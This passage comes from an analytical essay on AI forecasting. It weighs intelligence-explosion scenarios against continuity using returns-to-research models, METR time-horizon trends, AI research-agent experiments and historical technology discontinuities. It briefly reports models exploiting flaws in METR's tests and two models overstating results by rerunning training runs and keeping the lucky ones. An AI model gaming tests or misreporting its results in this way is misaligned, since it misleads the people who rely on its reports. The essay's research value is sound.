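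The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put this measure five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher, roughly the story's August 2027 milestone, to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress much. They put the chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

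They therefore again expected something close to the path in the original story, with more confidence than when they published it. But less than three months earlier, a speedup of at least 1.7 by November had less than a 4 percent chance even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one. METR's estimate is also uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3. At the bottom of that range, the part due to AI would be only about 1.2. On the other hand, several simpler extrapolations, some of which did not use METR's estimate, put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. A forecast for 2027 is therefore reasonable, but the group's medians have moved so much in a year that they could well move again.

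### What later scenarios treat as the default

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published its next long scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes their agreement as a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions. An intelligence explosion is still the default in this scenario, and the governments avoid it through a political decision. Even with the delay, only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

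Other writers avoid choosing a central case. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* consists of five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ in whether automated research leads to rapid progress or AI development levels off, and in whether one actor dominates or several compete. The Centre's team consulted the *AI 2027* group, among others, but made the explosion one possibility among several. No single path is presented as the official future, but a planner choosing whether to prepare for fast or slow progress still needs some idea of the odds.

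An intelligence explosion has also become a mainstream concern within AI companies. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. They described runaway progress as a real risk and said that nobody could predict exactly how much automation would speed up progress. This claim is weaker than saying that an explosion is the most likely future, but it is enough to justify preparing for one.

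## Is an intelligence explosion a break in the trend or its continuation?

AI scenarios could fairly be called surprise-free. In *AI 2027*, existing trends continue until AI can do AI research, and the resulting feedback causes the intelligence explosion.

Kahn and Wiener's multifold trend included an "increasing tempo of change". But ordinary exponential growth also speeds up in absolute terms. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every two years gains 1 in the first two years, 2 in the next two and 4 in the two after that. In an intelligence explosion, the percentage growth rate also keeps rising. The phrase fits both cases, so it doesn't show that Kahn and Wiener would have found an explosion unsurprising.

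The feedback already exists in a weak form. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026), AI agents at AI companies write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. The Institute thinks progress could speed up or slow down as AI takes over more of the work. Which happens depends on how strong the feedback is.

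### How strong must the feedback be?

Let S be the level of AI software, measured so that doubling S lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Suppose the growth rate of S, in percent per year, is proportional to S^k, where k is the gain from having more AI researchers minus the loss from ideas getting harder to find.

When S doubles, the company has twice the research labour, but each further percent of improvement takes more work because researchers have already used the easiest ideas. If it takes 1.62 times as much work, progress is 1.23 times as fast as before (2 ÷ 1.62), and k is 0.3. If it takes 2.46 times as much, progress is only 0.81 times as fast, and k is −0.3. If it takes twice as much, k is 0 and growth is exponential.

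The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

| k | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for three doublings (8-fold) | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.81 times as long | 2.5 years | 4.7 years |
| 0 | Equally long | 3 years | 10 years |
| −0.3 | 1.23 times as long | 3.7 years | 30 years |

With k = 0.3, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 5.3 years. With k = −0.3, growth continues indefinitely but keeps slowing. A modest difference in assumptions about how much harder ideas get to find is therefore enough to change the forecast from continuity to an explosion. Early evidence can't easily show which assumption is right, because after three doublings the explosive path is only six months ahead of the exponential one.

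Growth can't become infinite and must eventually slow, because any program needs some minimum amount of computation, experiments take time, and the number of chips in this model is fixed. With k = 0.3, a thousandfold improvement takes 4.7 years, and the infinitely many doublings after it would take only another eight months. If software can improve a thousandfold before it reaches its limits, those limits change little about the first 4.7 years. If it can improve only eightfold, it reaches the limit in 2.5 years with the feedback instead of 3 years without it, which few people would call an explosion.

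Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, treats the distance to the limits of progress as a separate quantity in its simulations. The other two main quantities are how much faster progress becomes when AI first automates research, and whether the pace then rises or falls.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers usually estimate a related number, r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. In the simple model, k equals 1 − 1/r, so progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

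Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research, and puts r between 1 and 4. The explosion is a "software" one because it needs no extra chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares a new estimate with earlier ones from Forethought and from Epoch AI, a group that measures AI progress.

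| Group | Data | Central r | Range | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | −0.20 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.07 |
| Forethought | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.17 |
| Epoch AI | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.21 |
| Epoch AI | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.47 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one range lies entirely above it. That range comes from language models, the most relevant field, so it probably deserves extra weight. The implied values of k hold only if doubling the labour doubles the rate of progress. If researchers partly duplicate each other's work, k is closer to zero in every row, though its sign stays the same.

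In Tadepalli's calculation, a small difference in growth rates determines whether AI feedback is strong enough for an intelligence explosion. After late 2022, the research staff of leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, while AI's efficiency, the useful work it could do with a given amount of computing power, grew about 2.5-fold a year. The ratio of these growth rates on a logarithmic scale, r, is 1.07. If efficiency had grown 2.3-fold a year, r would be about 0.97 and the feedback would be too weak. Tadepalli considers annual efficiency growth anywhere from about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold plausible.

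In these figures, steady growth in efficiency depended on more than doubling the number of people working on it every year, which no company can keep up for long. If hiring slows and nothing replaces it, progress should slow too. If AI takes over the research, its labour grows about 2.5-fold a year, just enough to replace the hiring. So the feedback from AI doing the research may be needed even to continue the old trend.

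An r of 1.07 would also produce a rather slow explosion. If the first doubling takes one year in both cases, a thousandfold improvement that takes ten years at k = 0 would still take about eight. A scenario in which superintelligence arrives within months of research being automated requires a higher r, a large initial speed-up, or both.

In the simple model, enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one, which seems false of both humans and AI. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the amount of research AI does per chip, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, companies have to spread the same chips over more and more tasks.

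Capability seems to be improving fast enough, with returns of 3.45 against a threshold of 1, though the range is 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too uncertain and come from past AI development. Efficiency was the weaker condition in 80 percent of the simulations, which is a more robust result. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

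### Would computing power become the bottleneck?

Tadepalli counts only the computing power needed to run AI researchers. Those researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, often by training new models. If a company has a thousand times as much research labour but the same number of chips, most of its new researchers may have to wait to run experiments.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose labour and computing power contribute equally to research at first, and a company then gets a hundred times as much labour but no more computing power. With an elasticity of 2, its research output rises about 30-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, output less than doubles, and with an elasticity of 0, it doesn't rise at all, because the extra labour is useless without more computing power.

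*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives two very different estimates of this elasticity for AI research. In the baseline model, labour and computing power are strong substitutes, so limited computing power need not stop an explosion. The alternative model accounts for the increasing computing power needed for experiments on the largest AI models, and its elasticity is close to 0. Data on the companies' research computing and wages are poor, so it is hard to tell which model is right.

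Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If the same training run needs half as much next year, a company can run twice as many with the same chips. This reply is good as long as small experiments are informative, but much weaker if ideas that work on small models often fail on the largest ones. Researchers would then have to test those ideas at full scale, where a single run may occupy a large part of the company's chips however efficient the algorithm is.

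Even if the objection is right, clever researchers could still speed up progress by choosing better experiments. A team that used to need ten large runs to find one improvement might need only three, which could make progress about three times faster. But this can't continue indefinitely, because there are only so many runs to cut. That suggests a large one-off gain followed by slower growth, unless experiments also keep getting cheaper.

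### Is METR's time-horizon trend speeding up?

The straight line that AI forecasters cite most often is the trend in METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a 12-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person 12 hours, though the model itself may take more or less time.

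Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives rough figures for the best models of each year:

| Year | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 30 seconds |
| 2023 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | 6 hours |
| 2026 (by May) | 12 hours |

Tadepalli reports from METR's data that the horizon doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, which is 3.6-fold growth a year. For the period since 2023, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a latest estimate, as of October 2026, of about 129 days (range 104 to 158), or sevenfold growth a year.

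Whether the trend is speeding up thus depends on the year from which it is measured. Recent models are clearly ahead of the trend since 2019. But from 2022 to 2025 the horizon in the table grew 8-fold, 10-fold and 9-fold in successive years, which is close to a straight line on a logarithmic graph. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days at the start of 2026 and also barely changed during the year. On this evidence, the growth rate rose once, around 2023 or 2024, and then stayed about the same.

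Epoch AI dates the change more precisely. The best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, grew 90 percent faster from April 2024 than in the two years before. Epoch also finds that the time horizon grew 40 percent faster from October 2024. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more training by trial and error. AI was doing little AI research then, so the speed-up shows that a trend can accelerate without AI speeding up AI research.

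A second speed-up could have happened without showing in the time horizon, because METR is running out of hard enough tasks. METR (2026) noted in a progress report that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less. On tasks longer than that, according to Metavert, reviewers judged at least 16 percent of the apparent successes illegitimate because the model had exploited a flaw in the test. R&D World reports one time-horizon estimate of 71 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with a range from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, the upper end being more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of its figures for that model robust.

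METR therefore looked for the speed-up inside a company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's research. They examined test results for released and unreleased models, staffing and computing data, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. This work produced the estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before and that AI was responsible for most of the difference. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up.

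The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the team analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably conclude that there had been one jump and otherwise no change of pace, but thinks the unreleased internal models rule this out.

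METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part most relevant to the compute objection. But the METR team had not expected to find much acceleration, which makes confirmation bias a less likely explanation for their finding.

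Even a confirmed doubling of the pace would not show that k is positive, because useful new tools could double it once and produce only a steeper straight line. A positive k requires the pace to rise again as software improves, which a comparison of two periods can't show. If METR repeats the study a year later and finds four times the original pace, without a matching rise in computing power or staff, that would be much stronger evidence of a positive k.

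### Can AI do the research itself?

The feedback model assumes that AI replaces researchers, so a more direct approach is to give AI a research question and see how it does. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not have looked up the answers. They gave each question to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for running the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results.

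The graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help, including repairing their own computing setups and running hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. The agents started with hypotheses much like the original authors' but dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

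The agents also responded badly to criticism. AI reviewers found many of the same faults that the human graders later did, and the agents' own review process never accepted a draft. The agents added caveats and made smaller claims, but neither started again with a new approach, though both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent the whole budget in just over two days but still did not produce an original contribution.

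Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They published the reviews and many of the records so others could judge. The low scores are hard to explain by bias alone, since the agents' own AI reviewers also rejected the papers.

In a test described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published but neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's improvement, but it made training much slower, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15 percent. Fable 5's method brought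 no improvement.

Both models overstated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the lucky ones. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This matters for the feedback because people then have to check everything, which takes up the time AI was supposed to save them. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method in their training data and still did not match it, so having the idea was not the only difficulty.

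These results are compatible with METR's finding that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, because AI can help researchers without replacing them. If AI did four-fifths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be five times as fast, but improving AI's performance on that four-fifths would not speed it up further. For now, the work left to people seems to include choosing what to try, knowing when to give up and judging whether a result is real.

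How long that will last is uncertain. Owen and Bye think recent models did far better than those of a year earlier would have. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a contest in which models tried to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. None invented a fundamentally new method, but Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 were much better than the others at choosing experiments and interpreting noisy results. AI companies may also need less originality than a conference does. If most of their progress comes from improving known methods against a measurable target, AI could already do much of it.

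In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The evidence up to November 2026 therefore suggests that AI's feedback into AI research is real and growing but still depends on people.

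### Three ways to extend the same data

A surprise-free projection continues what is already happening, but the writer still has to decide what to continue. The writer can hold the level of a trend constant, so that AI stays about as good as it is now. A company does this when it plans its hiring for the next two years around what today's AI can do. The writer can instead hold the growth rate constant, which gives a straight line on a logarithmic graph. A third option is to extend the causes of the growth, such as hiring, spending on chips and the feedback from AI research, and accept whatever path they produce.

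These choices give very different results for early 2028 when the projection starts from a 12-hour time horizon in early 2026. The 10 percent changes are only illustrations.

| What the writer extends | Assumption | Time horizon in early 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Level | No further improvement | 12 hours |
| Growth rate | Doubles every 129 days | About 600 hours, or 15 weeks of full-time work |
| Causes, with strong feedback | Each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last | About 2,900 hours, or a year and a half |
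| Causes, with weak feedback | Each doubling takes 10 percent more time than the last | About 310 hours, or eight weeks |

An intelligence explosion is therefore a discontinuity if a writer projects the growth rate forward, but a continuation if the writer projects the causes of growth forward and believes that r is well above 1. In the second case, steady exponential growth would be a surprise.

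Kahn and Wiener usually projected from the causes of a trend, which made their projection more accurate than a naive one for population but less accurate for US output. Anyone who projects an intelligence explosion from the causes of AI progress also risks being less accurate than a naive projection, and has much worse data on the returns to research than Kahn and Wiener had on births and deaths.

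## How often do technologies jump ahead of their trends?

A writer choosing between continuity and a break as the default needs to know how often technologies have jumped ahead of their trends. The fullest attempt to count such cases is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) by the research group AI Impacts, which kept expanding it until 2020. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its four main authors, later led the team that wrote *AI 2027*.

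### Counting jumps in years

AI Impacts measured a jump by how many years early the progress arrived. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new record of 800 units then represents 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years. The group counted jumps of at least 10 years and called those of at least 100 years large. Because a noisy or sparse trend can produce a jump by accident, it also judged whether each jump was robust, or clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend.

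The group looked for inventions that people thought had caused sudden progress, then searched for data on them. It examined 38 trends in 21 areas and found 88 jumps, of which 39 were large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and they came from ten events.

| Event | Trend | Jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
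| *Great Eastern* steamship, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by any object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
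| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large, robust jump. The average rate was about 0.1 percent per trend per year. At that rate, a single trend has a 3 percent chance of such a jump in thirty-three years, the period Kahn and Wiener looked ahead. But if a scenario covers twenty independent trends, the chance that at least one jumps is about 48 percent, so it is doubtful that all twenty will continue without a jump.

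These rates are rough. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it calls its results a loose upper bound for similar trends. But some of the trends include many centuries of slow progress, and nine of the ten events happened after 1850, so the modern rate may be higher than the average. Better records also make recent jumps easier to find, though.

### Nuclear weapons and penicillin

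Before 1945, the best explosives took roughly a thousand years to go from about half the power of TNT per kilogram to about twice its power, doubling about once every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT per kilogram, even counting the weight of the whole bomb. This was about 2,250 times the previous best, or about 11 doublings, which would have taken some 5,600 years at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact dates and values and gets about 7,000 years. Other assumptions about the earlier trend still give more than 3,000 years.

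Explosive power per dollar did not clearly improve with the first atomic bombs. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. An additional early atomic bomb cost about $335 million and had the power of 20,000 tons of TNT, or about $16,800 per ton. With the cost of developing the bomb and building the factories included, the first nine bombs cost about $111,000 per ton of TNT equivalent. The comparison is crude, partly because the price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb.

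A forecaster who tracked only cost would therefore have seen nothing unusual in 1945. The bomb's consequences came mostly from its explosive power per kilogram, which let a single aircraft destroy a city. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoothest on the measures people care about most, because they search hard for every small improvement. That is plausible, but people may not know which measure matters until after the jump.

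The famous invention of penicillin caused no jump in the trends AI Impacts checked. Syphilis deaths in the United States fell steeply around the time it arrived, but the fastest drop began slightly before doctors could have used it widely. Neither syphilis deaths nor cases got ten years ahead of their trend. An earlier drug, nicknamed the "magic bullet", was about as effective for patients who took it, though much more unpleasant. Penicillin may have caused a jump in the treatment of other infections, which AI Impacts did not examine.

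### Where jumps tend to happen

Sixteen of the trends measured a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, rather than how well it did its job or what it was worth. These averaged 4.6 jumps each, including the less robust jumps, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. Builders can make one feature extreme more easily if they don't mind what happens to the others. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and sold it after years of losses. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high, compared with a previous known record of about one mile, but it carried a small payload and was accurate enough only to hit a city.

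Some of the other jumps happened when a technology crossed a threshold. After 1903, aeroplane speeds rose much faster than ship speeds, but no aeroplane could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the Atlantic until 1919. The first to do so averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner, so years of steady improvement in aircraft showed up all at once in the record for Atlantic crossings. Rockets overtook aircraft in the same way in 1957. Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that someone who plotted rocket speeds separately could have predicted this second jump. A break in a broad trend may therefore be the continuation of a narrower trend that few people are watching.

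Grace also found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of these, at least one change coincided with a jump. For instance, the intensity of the brightest artificial light grew about half a percent a year until the 1940s, then about 90 percent a year for the next 65 years. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern is real, a writer who sees a jump should expect faster progress afterwards rather than a return to the old rate.

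A technology's growth rate can also change without a robust jump. After the invention of the printing press, the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43, so production grew fivefold in a century instead of doubling. Counting only robust jumps therefore underestimates how often technologies depart from their trends.

Measuring jumps in years also makes them very hard to find in fast-moving fields. To get ten years ahead of its trend, a technology that doubles once a century needs a leap of only 7 percent, while one that doubles every year needs a thousandfold leap. METR's time horizon, which doubles about every four months, would need a leap of about a billionfold. A hundredfold leap would transform the industry but be well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

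The result also depends on which curve the forecaster extends. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing linearly or exponentially. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing at an accelerating rate, along a hyperbola, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. The same hyperbola implied infinitely large ships in the late 1860s, but it took about forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*.

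### How a cautious baseline missed solar power

A baseline can be badly wrong even when a technology doesn't jump ahead of its trend. The world's annual solar installations rose about tenfold between 2015 and 2024, or 29 percent a year, while the main scenarios in the International Energy Agency's yearly *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly showed them levelling off or falling.

The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra made this pattern famous with a chart that pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) republished. In the chart, each new projection starts from the latest, higher level of installations and then stays roughly flat. Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions* (2024) reports that the projections have been too low every year since 2002. pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics* gives an early example,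 in which the world reached the IEA's figure for 2024 nine years ahead of schedule.

| Published | Projection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 180 GW of total capacity by 2024 | Reached in January 2015 |
| Early 2016 | About 50 GW added a year | About 100 GW a year by 2018 |
| 2018 | Additions fall to 90 GW a year by 2035 | 540 to 593 GW added in 2024 |
| 2022, net-zero scenario | Additions peak at 657 GW a year in 2040 | 540 to 593 GW added in 2024 |

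The net-zero scenario is the most striking because it describes a deliberate worldwide effort to eliminate emissions. Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer, who checked every *Outlook* from 1993 to 2022, note in pv magazine that its peak for 2040 was only slightly above what the world installed in 2024. They also found that the agency's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, so accuracy on slow-moving totals evidently does not guarantee accuracy on a fast-growing technology.

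A naive projection of continued growth would have been much closer than the projection of no growth after 2018. Installations grew from about 54 GW in 2015 to about 100 GW in 2018, a factor of 1.85. Growth by the same factor every three years would have taken them to about 340 GW in 2024. That is roughly 40 percent too low, while the no-growth projection was more than 80 percent too low.

The IEA defends these scenarios by saying they were never forecasts. *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) explains that the Current Policies Scenario is based on laws already in force, while the Stated Policies Scenario also accounts for what governments say they intend to do. This is a fair answer to journalists who report a scenario as a prediction.

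But fixed policies do not explain why growth should stop. Jonathan Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, notes that the cost of solar panels has fallen by 20 to 25 percent with each doubling of the total ever produced. The world had about 500 GW of solar power in 2018. Adding 100 GW a year for twenty years would have multiplied that by five, or about 2.3 doublings, and reduced costs by 40 to 50 percent. The baseline therefore assumed that people would buy the same amount each year even as panels got much cheaper. Koomey adds that if policies caused the earlier growth, keeping those policies should have allowed more growth.

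The agency says its current-policies case includes obstacles that slow new technologies, such as weak electricity grids and a lack of finance. It also concedes that "business as usual" would be a misleading name for this case, because the phrase implies that the change already under way will continue. The flat baseline therefore assumed a discontinuity.

Analysts who did intend to forecast also underestimated solar growth. According to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected in 2019 that installations would top out at 120 to 125 GW a year through 2024, but the industry soon passed that. pv magazine's *The future arrived early* (2025) describes a review of 40 studies and 150 scenarios that found that projected costs for renewable energy were consistently too high. So the assumption about policy can explain only part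 of the error.

Solar growth will slow eventually. Sustainability by Numbers' *Will oil and gas consumption keep rising through 2050?* (2025) criticises the IEA's latest current-policies case, which keeps installations at 540 GW a year until 2035, but grants that installations probably can't double many more times. *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports that the agency now forecasts 3,600 GW of new solar power between 2026 and 2031. That averages at least 600 GW a year but implies much slower growth than in the previous decade. If installations do level off, the flat baseline will be right for the first time in about two decades.

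### Two million years of economic growth

World economic growth has sped up enormously over history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson described this as a series of breaks. He fitted three periods of exponential growth to 54 estimates of world output over two million years.

| Period | Time for output to double | Doublings while it lasted | Speed compared with the previous period |
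|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 8.9 | — |
| Farming | 909 years | 7.6 | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | More than 9.2 by 2000 | About 140 times |

If growth in the next period sped up by either of the same two ratios, output would double every 9 to 16 days. Hanson later wrote that the history "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days. Even that estimate depends heavily on how the model was fitted. The real economy was doubling about every 15 years, and the model produced a doubling time of 6.3 years only by treating the industrial transition as incomplete until 2020. The lengths of past periods also implied that the next one would begin in 1976 or 1996, but both dates had passed when Hanson revised the paper in 2000.

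In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) instead fitted a single accelerating curve with random shocks. In his preferred version, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46 percent. This is the same kind of feedback as in the earlier model of AI software, with k equal to 0.55. The median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047. Roodman knows this is physically impossible and takes it as a sign that growth may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest.

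An older curve of this kind has already failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth had slowed since the 1960s, so a little over 8 billion people were alive on that date.

Even the claim that growth accelerated steadily before the industrial revolution is hard to establish. In an online discussion of his paper *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Ben Garfinkel reported fitting a similar equation to population up to 1700. The exponent was somewhere between about −0.2 and 0.5, where zero would mean ordinary exponential growth, but he thought the data were too poor for this to settle anything. Roodman objected that Hanson and most others had never specified how random errors enter their models, which leaves no rigorous way to say that one model fits better than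 another.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied with a simpler test. If population grew fivefold from the year 0 to 1700, the same rate over the previous ten thousand years would have multiplied it by about 13,000, which is far too much. This is a good argument that growth must have sped up at some point, but it can't show whether the acceleration was smooth or came in a few large steps.

The base rate of transitions depends on how one measures time. Two in the last ten thousand years gives a 0.7 percent chance of another in any thirty-three years. But on Hanson's figures, the two transitions occurred in about 26 doublings of output. The economy now doubles in about 19 years, so thirty-three years contain 1.7 doublings, and the chance is about 13 percent. Counting by doublings makes more sense if growth itself causes the transitions, for example because a larger economy has more people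 looking for new ideas. Two events are too few to estimate the rate precisely by either measure.

Recent data can suggest that percentage growth is slowing rather than accelerating. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find in *Is Growth Additive?* that productivity tends to grow by a constant amount, not a constant percentage. If it starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it reaches 166 after thirty-three years, compared with 192 if it grows by 2 percent a year. A writer can therefore find support for slowing, steady or accelerating growth by choosing which part of history to extend.

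### Does AI belong with these cases?

For most technologies, misreading steady growth is a much bigger risk than missing a jump. At AI Impacts' average rate, a trend has about a 0.6 percent chance of a large, robust jump in six years. Assuming in 2018 that solar installations would stop growing produced an error of more than fivefold over the next six years, even though installations never jumped ahead of their trend. A writer should therefore have a specific reason to expect an exponential trend either to stop or to jump.

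AI Impacts examined two trends in AI, and neither jumped by ten years. The best chess programs improved smoothly from 1984 to 2018, apart from a result in 2008 that was four years ahead of the trend. AlexNet, the neural network that helped start the deep learning boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead in labelling images correctly. However, the trend it was compared with covered only two years, and ten years is a very demanding threshold in a field that moves this fast.

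AI companies spend heavily on making their models more useful in general, and measures of this kind tend to change smoothly. But the effects could still arrive suddenly, as they did with transatlantic flight. An AI system that needs constant checking may save its users little time, while a slightly more reliable one could work alone. A writer who tracks only the number of jobs automated might then see a jump that someone tracking reliability would have expected.

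An intelligence explosion is harder to compare with these cases because it would involve technology that designs its own successors, which ships, explosives and solar panels do not do. The closest precedent is the world economy, in which more people and more wealth have helped to produce more ideas. That precedent is a reason to take the possibility of a large acceleration seriously, but the economy's two transitions took centuries or millennia and are very weak evidence about whether the next one would take months or decades.

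## What is the case for continuity as the default for AI?

AI could keep improving very quickly while the economy and everyday life change at about the pace of earlier technological revolutions. The best-developed argument for making this the default is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in 2025, coincidentally two weeks after *AI 2027* came out.

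Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", a category in which they include electricity and the internet, so the term doesn't mean unimportant. They think AI could eventually automate most of today's intellectual work, as machines took over most physical work. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species that may escape human control. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title.

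### From a better model to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that AI affects society through several stages, each with its own speed limit. Narayanan set out these stages in slides for a World Bank conference.

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around popular ideas |
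| Applications | An AI code editor | Studies of how much professionals gain from it | Making a capable system reliable |
| Early adoption | People building simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
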